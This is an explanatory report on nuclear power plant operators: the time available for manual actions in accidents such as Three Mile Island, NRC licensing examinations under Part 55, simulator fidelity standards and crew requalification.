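The first action is opening the closed valves on the emergency water supply to the steam generators. The crew had less than two minutes to do this if the limit is when the steam generators boil dry. The second action is closing the block valve behind the stuck relief valve. A reasonable limit for this is about 100 minutes into the accident, when the crew stopped the last coolant pumps and ended the forced flow through the core. The Davis-Besse crew faced the same fault in 1977, so its response provides a second timing for this action.

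| Action | Time available | Time taken | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the feedwater valves | Under 2 minutes | 8 minutes | More than 6 minutes too late |
| Close the block valve (Davis-Besse crew) | 100 minutes | About 20 minutes | About 80 minutes |
| Close the block valve (Three Mile Island crew) | 100 minutes | 142 minutes | 42 minutes too late |

Opening the feedwater valves would be a poor choice for a credited manual action, because two minutes leaves almost no time to diagnose the problem or correct a mistake. Better training might have helped the crew find the closed valves sooner, but a designer would still have to make the valves open automatically or ensure that they were always open.

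However, this result depends on which limit is used. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, so the crew would have had more than two minutes if the limit were core damage. The choice of limit can therefore determine whether a person is allowed to do the job, so it needs as much scrutiny as the crew's speed.

The two block valve crews took 81 minutes on average, within the 100 minutes available, but the NRC would reject the action because one crew missed the limit. The Davis-Besse time would pass comfortably. Even if a mistake had added 30 minutes, that crew would have finished in 50.

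The long delay in closing the block valve at Three Mile Island came almost entirely from diagnosis, since closing it is quick once somebody decides to. If the control room displayed the relief valve's true position and a procedure sent crews to the block valve, the designer could probably leave the action to operators. If some crews still failed to close the valve on the simulator, the designer would need one that closed automatically.

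### The 30-minute rule

Some countries set a fixed period for automatic control instead of judging each action separately. German design rules, for example, call for automatic systems to control an accident for the first 30 minutes, and the safety analysis may not rely on operator action before then.

The NRC instead applies its 30-minute figure to the margin between the time available and the time required, and a smaller margin leads only to a closer review. If an action takes five minutes and the plant can wait 20, the company could credit the action under the American approach, provided its analysis was sound and every crew passed the test. A 30-minute rule would require the company to automate the action, however fast its crews were.

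The United States also has an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, that once came closer to a fixed rule. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, describes the standard's criteria as minimum times a design must allow before its analysis can count on an operator's action. The latest edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time each action needs.

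With a fixed period, nobody can use an optimistic estimate of how fast people work to justify requiring action sooner. The crew also has time to understand the situation before anything depends on them. But a fixed period requires more automation, and every added automatic function can fail or start when it shouldn't. It also doesn't ensure that the crew can perform later actions. A task that becomes due after 40 minutes may still be too difficult, which is presumably why the NRC has not set a time after which actions are exempt from evaluation.

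Neither approach stops an operator from acting early. The 30-minute rule limits only what the safety analysis may assume, so it would not have kept Frederick from cutting back the injection at Three Mile Island. Preventing that kind of mistake requires a condition on when operators may turn a system off, like the one the NRC issued after the accident.

The fixed period seems safer where nobody can test real crews on an accurate simulator, because the American method depends on the accuracy of its measured times. Where such tests are possible, the American method shows more accurately what people can do.

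### How the analysis goes wrong

The most likely error is underestimating how long operators need. Analysts often rely on the judgement of experienced people, which the NRC warns can be biased, with uncertainty that is hard to measure. The NRC also notes that the published times in the older edition of ANSI/ANS-58.8 were validated on analogue controls and may be wrong for digital ones. An operator who used to glance at a gauge may now have to find the right screen first. Simulator tests reduce these errors but probably do not remove them, because a crew that is being timed expects something to go wrong.

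Another error is to credit a manual action without tracing where the crew's displays get their information. Analysts may confirm that the switch is separate and the crew is well trained, but miss that the reading the crew needs comes through the failed software. Reviewers find this harder to spot as plants connect more functions to the same networks and screens.

Upgrades can also remove manual control without anyone deciding to give it up. When a company replaces a panel of switches with touchscreens, each function may still have a button, but the button is now part of the software. A plant can also lose its backup over two upgrades. The first makes the protection system digital and relies on an old analogue panel as the backup. The second, years later, moves that panel onto the same digital system. Each change may look reasonable alone, but together they leave the crew with no independent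 control. The NRC therefore has its reviewers check whether a modification reduces the separation or diversity described in the plant's safety report.

Finally, crews may become less able to use the controls, even if the controls remain in place. Staff, procedures and equipment change, so the time operators needed to complete an action when the NRC approved it may no longer be accurate ten years later. The NRC does not expect companies to repeat all the simulator tests, but it does expect them to keep monitoring whether operators can still perform each credited action reliably.

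## Examining and licensing an operator

The simulator trials that support a credited manual action use licensed operators, so they depend on how the NRC licenses operators. Under Part 55 of the NRC's regulations, an applicant must complete the company's training, pass a medical examination, make several changes to a reactor's power, and pass a written examination and an operating test. Examiners use the NRC's manual NUREG-1021, *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*.

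This section illustrates the steps with a hypothetical candidate. She has a mathematics degree, works as an engineer at a plant with one reactor, and wants a senior operator's licence without having been an operator first.

### Before the examination

Since 2022, industry guidelines have let companies accept such candidates with a degree in a "related science" instead of engineering, if the course included enough engineering, mathematics, chemistry and physics. According to the NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024), 15 of 883 applicants over two years entered by this route. All 15 passed, including graduates in nursing and automotive technology. The group is small, but its results give no sign that wider entry lowered the standard.

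eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, the current text of the rule, sets no length for the training. Companies normally use what the rule calls a systems approach. They analyse the job, derive learning objectives from it, build the course around those objectives, test trainees against them, and revise the course based on how graduates perform at work. A licence class usually lasts well over a year, with time in the classroom, on the simulator and in the plant.

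The trainee spends part of that time on shift, working alongside the crew as an extra person. The NRC used to expect at least three months of this, or roughly 500 hours. In 2022 it dropped the figure and let companies with accredited programmes work out how much their trainees need. One company has since cut the period to six weeks. The NRC could not tell from the records it had seen whether proper analysis supported the cut, and it recommended that its regional examiners check such changes.

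A physician must also examine the candidate. The company certifies the result to the NRC, which relies on that certificate and can attach conditions to the licence if her health falls short of the standard. The company must also certify her training and show that it needs another operator, so nobody can get a licence on their own before looking for a job.

### Five changes of power

A new applicant must have carried out at least five significant control manipulations, actions that change the reactor's power or its chain reaction. Operators moving up to a senior licence can rely on their previous time at the controls. From 1987, applicants at operating plants had to perform all five manipulations on the real reactor.

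Companies found this difficult, mostly because power reactors run steadily for months, with few occasions to change power. *Rulemaking Plan for Changes to 10 CFR Part 55*, by the NRC's chief staff official (Travers, 1999), describes how crews restarting a plant after a long shutdown had to interrupt the rise to full power so that trainees could take turns at the controls. Some companies reported higher costs from delays or from changing power only to satisfy the rule. They also argued that a simulator offered a wider range of exercises and more time for individual teaching.

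The NRC agreed, and since November 2001 applicants have been able to perform the manipulations on a plant-referenced simulator. In its Federal Register notice, the agency cited better simulators and 14 years of experience with them. The simulator must reproduce the reactor's most recent fuel load, and the applicant must complete each exercise without departing from the procedures or the approved scenario. The NRC had first proposed that the simulator match the plant at the time of the applicant's operating test. It dropped that wording after the industry's trade group objected that a refuelling shutdown or a change of test date could disrupt the schedule.

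The candidate can therefore receive a licence without having changed the power of a real reactor. Travers argued, fairly, that the manipulations were only a small part of an applicant's preparation. But the change makes her time on shift more important, because that is now where she learns how the real plant behaves. The NRC no longer sets a minimum for that time. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* (2024) found that the latest edition of the manual had lost earlier guidance on how to prove that a trainee had performed the manipulations.

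### Who writes the examination

The company and the NRC share the work of examining.

| Part | What it measures | Who writes it | Who approves it | Who gives and grades it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written examination | Knowledge of the plant, its procedures and the physics | Usually the company | NRC | Usually the company; the NRC reviews the grading |
| Plant walkthrough | Ability to carry out single tasks | Usually the company | NRC | NRC |
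| Simulator scenarios | Diagnosis, control and teamwork as events unfold | Usually the company | NRC | NRC |

A company can ask the NRC to write the examination instead, but few do. Companies prepared 424 of 462 examinations from 2008 to 2017, according to the NRC's *Initial Licensing Examination Performance Over Past 10 years*. Until the NRC began letting companies write the examinations in the 1990s, its own examiners or contractors wrote them all.

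The danger of company-written examinations is that people who want the applicants to pass also know the questions. In its *Operator Licensing Program Feedback*, a collection of answers to companies' queries, the NRC acknowledges that these examinations raised concerns about independence, security and public confidence. Anyone who learns the content must therefore sign a security agreement and stop coaching the applicants or signing off their practical training. Examiners may not reuse a task or scenario on the next day's applicants. One company asked whether the locked room where it kept the papers could have removable ceiling tiles. The NRC advised locking the papers in a cabinet overnight if someone could climb over the wall unseen.

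Companies have complained that these limits force them to employ extra instructors, but the NRC has kept the limits. It also requires each regional office to write one complete examination a year so that its examiners stay in practice.

### The written examination

A candidate for an operator's licence answers 75 multiple-choice questions. A senior operator candidate answers the same kind of questions, plus 25 on the senior job. The rule lists 14 subjects for operators, from reactor theory and emergency systems to procedures and radiation safety. It lists seven more for senior candidates, including the limits in the plant's licence, the choice of procedures in an emergency, and fuel handling.

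Exam writers work from a long list of the knowledge and abilities that a job analysis has identified. They pick items largely at random and write a question for each. This ties the exam to the work and stops instructors from teaching only a few predictable topics.

According to the NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*, an operator needs 60 correct answers out of 75, or 80%. A senior candidate needs 80 out of 100 overall and at least 70% on the 25 senior questions, which means 18 correct answers.

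Applicants also took a separate national examination in "generic fundamentals" (reactor theory, heat transfer, and how common components such as valves and pumps work) until the NRC ended it in September 2021. Since March 2022, each plant's own written examination has included at least six questions on these subjects, with an average of 6.8. The NRC's February 2026 presentation, *The Future of Operator Licensing*, lists this change among the agency's steps to license operators more efficiently. The NRC Office of the Inspector General supported the change on the grounds that it saved money, made scheduling easier, and tied the questions more closely to operators' work.

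However, the fundamentals no longer have their own pass mark. A candidate could get all six fundamentals questions wrong and still pass if she missed no more than nine of the other 69. The NRC closed a similar gap for emergency procedures after Three Mile Island. The crew there had also not understood the behavior of boiling water, which is one of the fundamentals.

An NRC employee's formal dissent, known as a differing professional opinion, led the agency to study the effect more closely. It looked at 625 applicants, 72% of whom had taken the old examination. Those applicants averaged 88% on the fundamentals questions and the others averaged 86%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both groups, 23 applicants answered half or fewer of these questions correctly.

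These early results are reassuring but limited, because the training programmes had developed around the old examination and any decline in teaching would take years to appear. The NRC plans to keep collecting data until 2027. The old examination did not guarantee lasting knowledge either. In December 2022 a crew withdrew control rods too far during a startup and exceeded the plant's limit on how fast power could rise. The NRC linked the event partly to the operators' knowledge of reactor fundamentals, and it had licensed them under the earlier standards.

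### The operating test

The operating test requires candidates to do the work and explain it. In the walkthrough, an examiner gives the candidate individual tasks in the control room and around the plant, such as starting a system or finding a piece of equipment. In the simulator, the candidate and a crew work through scenarios that combine equipment failures with an emergency.

A test generally has three to five scenarios, each with at least two critical tasks. A critical task is a step the crew must perform correctly and in time to protect safety, and examiners must agree beforehand on what counts as failure. The NRC gives the example of a task that requires the operator to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. This is too vague without a lower limit, because an operator who waits until the pressure reaches zero has still met the requirement.

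The NRC audited 14 operating tests from 2022 and 2023 and found two critical tasks that candidates may have been unable to fail. In one, the crew had to complete the task before they could reach the point that marked failure. Three of the tests also used time limits with no clear basis. For two of these limits, the only recorded justification was that management had agreed to them.

The grading also changed in 2022, and examiners now deduct more for mistakes with serious consequences. The February 2026 presentation describes the new grading as better aligned with safety significance. A deficiency counts as "significant" if, for example, it causes an avoidable reactor trip or sets off emergency equipment, and as "critical" if it involves a critical task. The NRC deducts three points for one critical deficiency, and a candidate with more than one fails the simulator test, however well she did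 otherwise.

### Grading one candidate

Suppose the candidate answers 68 of the 75 operator questions correctly and 18 of the 25 senior questions.

| Part | Her result | Needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, overall | 68 + 18 = 86 of 100 | 80 | Pass |
| Written, senior questions | 18 of 25, or 72% | 70% | Pass |
| Walkthrough | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Pass |
| Simulator | One significant and one critical deficiency | No more than one critical deficiency, and sufficient marks | Pass, if her other marks are high enough |

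With one more wrong answer on the senior questions, she would have scored 85 overall but only 68% on that part, and she would have failed. Because the senior questions have their own pass mark, a candidate can't make up for weak judgement about licence limits and procedures with strong knowledge of the panels.

In her first simulator scenario, a controller fails and the water level in a steam generator falls. She is slow to direct the crew to take manual control, and the reactor trips automatically. The trip keeps the simulated plant safe, but the examiners decide that a normal response would have avoided it, so they record a significant deficiency and deduct marks.

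In a later scenario, a steam generator tube ruptures. The crew has to isolate the damaged steam generator before a stated limit, and she gives the order too late. This is a critical deficiency, and she loses three points in the skill the examiners judge to be at fault. She can still pass if her other marks are good enough, but if she misses a second critical task, she fails the simulator test regardless of her 86 on the written paper.

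The manual lets the NRC fail a candidate whose marks would indicate a pass. This discretion can help examiners catch a dangerous candidate whom the scoring missed, but it also makes consistency between examiners harder to guarantee.

If she fails, she can apply again after two months, with a statement from the company describing her additional training. She must wait six months after a second denial to apply a third time, and two years before each later application. She can ask to skip the part she has already passed. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that some earlier decisions on such requests had not followed the manual, so applicants in different regions may have been treated differently.

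### What the licence allows

The NRC's regional office issues the licence for six years. It covers only the named plant and the controls it specifies, and it ends early if the operator leaves the company or the company no longer needs the operator to hold it. The NRC can waive the examination for an applicant who has extensive recent experience at a comparable plant, but the applicant must still know the new plant's procedures.

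To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each calendar quarter in a position that requires a licence. If she falls short, she must spend 40 hours on shift under another licence holder, including a full tour of the plant, before she can work alone again. She must also have a medical examination every two years, take part in drug and alcohol testing, and complete the company's requalification programme.

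These terms may change. The NRC's February 2026 presentation included a planned revision of Part 55. PRIA's *NRC Updates Records for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Licenses*, a page on a site that tracks federal rules, lists a proposal with the same title as open for comment until 9 November 2026.

### What the pass rates show

Nearly everyone who sits the examination passes, and the 2022 changes made little difference.

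| Pass rate | Examinations in 2020–2021 | April 2022 to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 96.5% | 97.1% |
| Written examination | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Operating test | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The rates have risen somewhat since fiscal 2016, when about 95% of operator candidates and 94% of senior candidates passed. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Performance Trends between Fiscal Years 2013* attributes the long-term improvement among senior candidates mainly to better results on the operating test.

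Pass rates may be high because weak trainees drop out before the NRC examines them. The company must certify that each applicant is ready and may give a practice examination first, and the published rates omit anyone who leaves before the NRC examination. Even so, strikingly few candidates, about three in a thousand, fail the operating test, which is the part closest to the job. Across 75 operating tests, examiners recorded only 11 critical deficiencies. Either the companies screen their trainees very well or the test rarely separates adequate operators from poor ones, and pass rates alone are not enough to tell which.

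They also cannot show how well the examination predicts performance at work. The 1979 crew had scored above average. A proper test would compare candidates' marks with how they later handled unexpected events, but this would be difficult with so few failures and so few real emergencies.

The NRC's indirect evidence is its inspection record. In 2023 its inspectors made 466 findings at American plants. Six concerned training, and none pointed to weak fundamentals. But the NRC didn't train its regional inspectors to recognise weak fundamentals until that spring, so before then inspectors may have seen the signs and recorded them as something else.

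### Memorised answers

Applicants can also pass by recognising questions they have seen before. The NRC published past papers from the old fundamentals examination as question banks. According to the NRC's *Generic Fundamentals Examinations*, about 13,000 people took that examination from 1989 onwards and scored about 91% on average. Either good teaching or familiarity with the published questions could explain that average.

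The banks remain in use. In one 2022 examination that the NRC audited, four of the six fundamentals questions came from the bank without being adapted to the plant. Across 14 examinations, reviewers found flaws in nine of 96 fundamentals questions. One question was about what a control room display would show if there were a break in the circuit of a thermocouple, a type of temperature sensor. The bank's answer was based on a simple textbook circuit, but the plant's circuit was more complex and its display would have behaved differently. A candidate who had memorised the bank's answer would have been marked correct even though the answer was wrong for her plant.

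Random sampling and new questions reduce this problem, but they take time. The NRC now allows companies to repeat questions from training quizzes and the previous two licensing examinations, although they must still keep the written examination from becoming predictable. The simulator is a better safeguard because a candidate who recognises an accident still has to manage it with other people as conditions change.

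### Too few candidates

The system also depends on a steady supply of trainees. The 883 applicants from June 2022 to June 2024 took 74 examinations, with about 12 people in each. A plant that loses several members of one class may wait more than a year for replacements, and it cannot simply hire licensed operators from elsewhere, because their licences do not transfer. The NRC also has a limited number of examiners, and it warns companies that they may have to move an examination by a few weeks at busy times.

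A shortage of operators makes every other weakness worse. A company that needs operators has more reason to send borderline candidates, shorten their time on shift, or write an easy exam, and experienced staff who could teach may have to cover shifts instead. The NRC's approval of the written exams and its control of the operating test matter most at such a plant. Accepting a wider range of degrees helps a little, but fewer than 2% of applicants have used this option.

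### Licensing the person or trusting the company

Other countries divide the responsibility differently, though Canada is close to the American model. Its regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, certifies reactor operators and shift supervisors individually, but the companies run the examinations under its rules.

Britain holds the company responsible for its operators' competence. Every nuclear site licence requires the company to use suitably qualified and experienced people and to appoint "duly authorised persons" to control operations that affect safety. The state does not examine or license these people, but if the regulator considers someone unfit, it can make the company remove them. In France, EDF, which runs all the country's power reactors, authorises its own operators, and the regulator inspects EDF's arrangements for doing so.

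Japan combines the two approaches. Each reactor must have a chief engineer who has passed a national examination, and the person in charge of a shift must meet criteria set by the regulator. The company qualifies the rest of the crew.

The main argument for licensing individuals is independence. A company may hesitate to fail someone it has trained for more than a year and needs on shift next month, while a government examiner has no stake in the result. The regulator can also suspend one operator without acting against the whole plant. An operator with a personal legal duty may also find it easier to shut down a reactor when managers want to keep it running.

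The argument for making the company responsible for operators' competence is that competence depends on more than what each operator knows. The company also chooses the instructors, writes the procedures and sets the rosters. A regulator that judges the company's arrangements as a whole can also cover maintenance workers and managers. State licences may weaken the company's responsibility if it treats them as proof that its training is good enough. Metropolitan Edison's training programme had met the NRC's standard, and the managers who neglected the programme did not need licences.

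The two approaches are closer in practice than in law. An American company trains the candidate, certifies her health, usually writes both tests and grades one of them. The state forms its independent judgement mainly by approving the tests and watching her work in the plant and the simulator. If a country kept only one part of individual licensing, the best choice would probably be the outside examiner at the simulator, because a company under pressure to fill its shifts would find simulator performance the hardest part to judge fairly. The examiner would still need critical tasks that a candidate can fail.

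## Requalifying crews on a faithful simulator

An operator may hold a licence for decades without facing a serious accident in her own plant, but she will face many on the simulator. Her company uses it to teach her, test her every year and decide whether she goes back on shift. If the simulator behaves differently from the plant, she will learn to expect the wrong behaviour from the plant.

### What the simulator has to copy

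A plant-referenced simulator copies one plant, which the NRC calls its reference plant. It models the systems that operators operate from the control room, includes the consoles, and lets the crew use the plant's own procedures. Section 55.46 of the NRC's rules (eCFR, *Simulation facilities*) also requires the simulator to respond as engineers expect the plant to, both to operators' actions and to normal conditions, disturbances and accidents.

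A list of 27 items in the requalification rule, section 55.59, partly sets the simulator's scope. The items include startups, lost pumps, failed instruments, stuck control rods and damaged fuel. One entry under loss of coolant is the behaviour of reactor water at its boiling point, the condition the crew at Three Mile Island did not recognise.

The NRC's 1987 rule gave companies until May 1991 to have a simulator or an approved substitute. Twenty years later, 72 plant-referenced simulators served about 4,500 licensed operators at 104 reactors, according to the NRC's guide to meeting the rule, *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training, License Examinations* (2011). Some reactors shared a simulator.

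The guide endorses an industry standard, ANSI/ANS-3.5, for how closely a simulator must match the plant, which the rule does not specify. A company may use another method if it can justify it. The standard covers the panels, their markings, the control room environment and the mathematical model behind them. It also covers the instructor's station, where the instructor sets the starting conditions, introduces malfunctions and plays the part of staff working elsewhere in the plant.

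Two of the standard's headings, real time and repeatability, are very important for testing. A tank that takes 20 minutes to empty in the plant must also take 20 minutes in the simulator, or the crew's times won't show how quickly it would act in the plant. If the same actions from the same starting point gave different results, examiners could not tell whether a crew did badly because it lacked skill or because it was unlucky.

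### Checking the copy against the plant

The 2018 edition of the standard, published by the American Nuclear Society (2019), names five kinds of performance test.

| Test | What engineers check |
|---|---|
| Steady state | Whether readings at stable power match the plant's within set tolerances |
| Transient | Whether the model responds correctly to a disturbance |
| Scenario-based | Whether the simulator behaves as expected throughout a training or examination scenario |
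| Reactor core | Whether the simulated fuel behaves like the plant's fuel |
| Post-event | Whether the simulator reproduces an event that has happened at the plant |

The last test is the most convincing because it uses a record of how the plant behaved when something went wrong. Most plants have never had a large pipe break, so for that accident engineers can only compare the simulator with a calculation of what would happen. The NRC's definition of performance testing allows this by referring to "actual or predicted" plant performance. But if the calculation and the simulator share a mistaken assumption, they will agree and the simulator will pass.

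Replaying the 1977 Davis-Besse event on Babcock & Wilcox's simulator might have changed what happened at Three Mile Island. This post-event test would have revealed that the simulator could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell. The standard did not include post-event testing until 2009. In its guide, the NRC encourages companies to do the testing within 120 days of an event but does not require them to meet that deadline.

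Scenario-based testing has a different gap. The NRC expects it for licensing examinations, annual requalification tests and the changes of power that applicants perform on a simulator, but exempts other training scenarios. A crew may therefore practise all year on scenarios that nobody has checked in this way and not see a checked one until the annual test. The other four kinds of test still apply to the simulator as a whole, but they may miss a fault that appears only in a particular combination of failures.

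A company must keep testing its simulator throughout the simulator's life and correct the errors it finds. eCFR gives no deadline for corrections, but the company must show any uncorrected test failures to NRC inspectors when they prepare for an operating test or a requalification inspection. It must keep its test results for four years, or until newer ones replace them.

The simulator has to be updated when the plant changes. The standard calls for a record of the plant design on which the simulator is based, a process for controlling changes, and checks that each change works. Even so, the simulator can't match the plant at all times. If a company replaces a control panel during a refuelling shutdown, its crews run the plant with the old panel until the shutdown begins, but they need to practise on the new one before the reactor restarts. Whichever panel the simulator has will be the wrong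 one for part of that period, and instructors have to tell crews about the difference.

Refuelling also changes how the reactor responds to its control rods. The simulator has to model the latest fuel load only when applicants use it for their required changes of power. Under the NRC's guide, a simulator used for requalification can model any fuel load that the plant has used. Using an older load probably matters little when a crew practises for a pipe break, where the main task is removing heat, but it could matter when they practise a startup.

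### Negative training

An inaccurate simulator can leave a crew worse off than no simulator because it can teach them responses that are wrong for the real plant, a problem trainers call negative training.

Suppose a backup pump in the simulator starts when an operator turns a switch, but the pump in the plant needs a reset button pressed first. After several years of practice, the operator turns the switch without thinking and looks at the next instrument. An operator who had never practised might have read the procedure and found the reset. In Rasmussen's terms, repetition has moved the action from rule-based to skill-based behaviour, which is fast because the person no longer checks each step.

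Negative training can also come from a modeling error that makes a dangerous condition look harmless, or from a simulator's inability to produce an event at all. The crew at Three Mile Island, for example, had never seen pressurizer level and pressure move in opposite directions on their simulator.

The risk of negative training is greatest when plants share a simulator. A company that wants to train one plant's crews on another plant's simulator must show the NRC that the differences are too small to cause such training. The NRC asks the company to compare the plants' systems, licence limits, procedures, control room layouts and behaviour. Small differences in layout may be harder to manage than large ones, because a crew in a plainly different room knows it has to look for each switch.

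Companies also use simpler simulations in classrooms and on personal computers. NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training, License Examinations* (2022), a working draft of the next guide, notes that they are widely used and accepts this use where the software comes directly from the full simulator. An error in the full simulator would then also appear in the classroom.

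### Simulators for plants under construction

New plants need licensed operators before they load fuel, so the operators need a simulator of the plant before it is finished. This was a problem at Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia. Southern Nuclear, the facility licensee, had received permission to build and run the reactors based on criteria that its control room design would have to meet later. It had not finished the design when it needed to examine its first operators, so its simulator could not qualify as plant-referenced.

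Southern Nuclear asked the NRC to approve the simulator under a separate provision for Commission-approved simulators. It wanted to give licensing examinations on the simulator until the simulator could qualify as plant-referenced. The provision requires a company to describe the simulator's components, its performance tests and their results, and how the company will keep examinations secure. The NRC grants approval if it finds the simulator suitable for testing operators of that plant.

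The arrangement solved a scheduling problem, but it risked negative training because crews could learn a panel that designers later changed. The NRC now advises that the simulator for licensing examinations should be based on the control room design that results from testing with people. It also notes that a company can avoid the problem by finishing its control room design earlier. An NRC team later recommended steps for declaring a simulator plant-referenced and began the longer-term work of writing general criteria for approving simulators that are not plant-referenced.

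The 2022 working draft went further on experience. It described a reference plant that "may or may not be actually constructed" and let applicants use the fuel load that the company intended to install first. Until the plant is built, such a simulator can be checked only against the design, so the first months of operation test the simulator as much as the reactor.

The NRC published a later version of this draft, DG-1384, in April 2026, and companies could comment until 15 May. According to the notice announcing it, the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), the new guide would endorse the 2018 edition of ANSI/ANS-3.5 instead of the 2009 edition. Existing plants would generally not have to adopt the new guide.

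The main practical difference between the two editions is that the 2018 edition no longer lists malfunctions that a simulator should be able to produce. The 2009 edition had such a list, and an appendix that described particular disturbances. The drafting committee removed both because many entries did not apply to new reactor designs. It considered a separate list for each design but found that unwieldy. Companies now choose malfunctions by analysing the operators' job and the accidents their plant was designed to withstand.

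This makes sense for a reactor that lacks some of the pumps on the old list, but it also gives a company more room to leave out something hard to model. The 27 items in section 55.59 remain a partial safeguard, because a guide cannot override a rule.

The committee also discussed the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where operators struggled for days with little or no electrical power. It decided that very long scenarios and emergency drills were outside the standard's scope. Companies may still use their simulators for both, but a simulator can meet the standard without being tested on an accident that lasts several shifts.

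### The two-year cycle

A requalification programme may last no more than 24 months, and the next must follow promptly, so operators are always enrolled in one. Under section 55.59, in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, they must pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. The written examination draws on the same subjects as the original licensing examination, and the operating test covers a broad sample of the same practical skills.

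The rule lists 27 items for operators to practise. They must go through 12 of them every year, including startups, shutdowns, leaks of reactor water and the loss of feedwater, and the other 15 every two years. They can use the simulator for anything they do not get a chance to do in the plant. A senior operator gets credit for directing the work, so she may meet the requirement without touching a control. That reflects her job, but it also means that her manual skills may fade without anyone recording it.

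The model also requires lectures in subjects where test results and experience at the plant show a weakness. Operators must keep up with changes to the plant and regularly review every procedure for abnormal conditions and emergencies. If a crew practises an emergency in the real control room instead of the simulator, it talks through its actions without moving the controls.

A company may replace these requirements for lectures, practice and evaluation with a programme built on the systems approach to training, if the NRC approves it. The company then uses its own analysis of the operators' job to decide what to teach and how often. This lets it spend more time on the accidents that matter most at its plant. But the programme also depends on the quality of that analysis, which outsiders find harder to check than a list of 27 items.

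The company has to keep each operator's examination papers, answers, test results and records of extra training until the NRC renews the licence. At renewal, the company states that the operator has completed the programme, and the NRC must find that she has passed her tests and performed satisfactorily on the job.

### Staying active

An operator who passes every test can still lose the right to work the controls, because the licence also requires recent time on shift. The quarterly minimum is 56 hours for someone on eight-hour shifts and 60 hours for someone on twelve-hour shifts. Hours count only when the operator is responsible for the work, so time a manager spends observing in the control room does not count.

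Sixty hours is little more than a tenth of a normal working quarter. The minimum lets instructors and managers keep their licences, which is useful because they bring recent control-room experience to their other work. It does not ensure that they encounter anything unusual, because five quiet night shifts satisfy the rule as well as five shifts during a startup.

After a lapse, the operator must spend the 40 supervised hours in the job she will return to, including the formal handovers between shifts. The company must also certify that her qualifications are up to date, so the 40 hours cannot make up for a missed requalification test. A senior operator licensed only for fuel handling needs one supervised shift.

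An operator who missed the minimum by one shift and one who spent a year in an office must both complete the same 40 hours under supervision. That looks short for the second operator. The requalification programme will have kept her in practice with emergencies, but she may have lost her feel for the plant's ordinary behaviour, such as which alarms come and go and which valve sticks.

### One crew's year in hours

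Part 55 does not specify a number of training hours. The usual pattern of one training week in six suits a plant with six crews, since one can train while the others cover the shifts. This pattern gives each crew eight or nine training weeks a year. Suppose this plant manages eight because it suspends training during a refuelling shutdown. At 40 hours a week, each crew gets 320 hours. In a year with a written examination, the company might divide them as follows.

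| Activity | Hours |
|---|---|
| Classroom: procedures, physics, plant changes and events elsewhere | 128 |
| Simulator training, including discussion afterwards | 120 |
| Practising individual tasks in the control room and plant | 24 |
| Annual operating test | 16 |
| Written examination and review | 8 |
| Time held back for retraining and retests | 24 |
| Total | 320 |

If the crew also has five weeks of leave, 39 weeks remain for ordinary work, or about 1,560 hours. Operators used to learn more during those hours than they do now. The American Nuclear Society points out that many plants run steadily from one refuelling to the next, which is good for the company but gives operators fewer disturbances to learn from. Operators therefore need the simulator for experience that an earlier generation got from the plant.

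The crew in this example spends 120 hours a year in simulator training. Part of that time goes to discussion, startups and minor faults, which may leave no more than a few dozen hours for severe accidents. A company that cancels one training week to cover a staff shortage cuts the year's total by an eighth.

### One crew in a test scenario

In the same plant's annual test, the crew consists of a shift manager, a unit supervisor, a technical advisor and two operators at the panels. The simulated reactor is at full power, with one of its two backup feedwater pumps out of service for maintenance. The examiners wrote the following scenario and agreed on its limits beforehand.

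| Minute | Malfunction | Response | Critical task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A pressure instrument reads too high, so the automatic spray comes on and the true pressure falls | Compare other instruments and close the spray by hand | No |
| 20 | One main feedwater pump stops | Reduce power to match the remaining water supply | No |
| 35 | The other main pump stops, and the automatic reactor trip fails | Trip the reactor by hand | Yes, before the steam generators reach a stated level |
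| 36 | The remaining backup pump fails to start | Start it by hand | Yes, before the steam generators reach a second, lower level |
| 37 | A relief valve opened by the rising pressure sticks open | Close the block valve and keep injection running | Yes, before the reactor water begins to boil |

The first two events test routine skills and let the crew settle down. The last three come within about two minutes, and the final one is easy to miss because the crew is busy with the other two. Parts of the scenario resemble the Three Mile Island accident, but this crew has a position indicator on the relief valve and a display of the margin to boiling.

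Suppose the operator responsible for feedwater does not notice that the backup pump is idle. The supervisor, following the emergency procedure, checks whether heat has a way out of the reactor and asks for the feedwater flow. The operator sees that it is zero and starts the pump with three minutes to spare. The crew has completed the critical task. The examiners still record the operator's lapse, and he may need more training because on another day he might have a less attentive supervisor.

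Now suppose the relief valve fails. One operator sees the pressure falling and says so, but nobody acknowledges him. The other reports a high pressurizer level. Each has read his panel correctly and carried out every order he received. But nobody connects the two readings, and the reactor water boils before the supervisor orders the block valve shut. The crew has missed a critical task and should fail the scenario, but it is harder to say that either operator should fail individually.

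Requalification needs to grade both the individual operators and the crew, because a capable crew can cover for a weak member for years, and five people who are each capable can still work poorly together. A company should also be careful about moving people between crews after the test. The crew grade describes a group that worked together on one day, and it is weaker evidence of how a crew drawn from several groups would perform.

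### After a failure

When an operator fails, section 55.59 allows the NRC to demand extra training and proof that she has completed it before she returns to licensed duties. The company normally acts first. It takes the operator or crew off licensed work, identifies what went wrong, retrains them and tests them again. The rule's model programme includes an accelerated course for people whose results clearly show they need one.

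The retest should use a different scenario that calls for the same skill. If the crew in the example repeated the stuck relief valve scenario, everyone would be watching for it, and the examiners would learn only that the crew remembered it from last week. A small leak elsewhere in the system would test whether the crew had learned to compare their readings.

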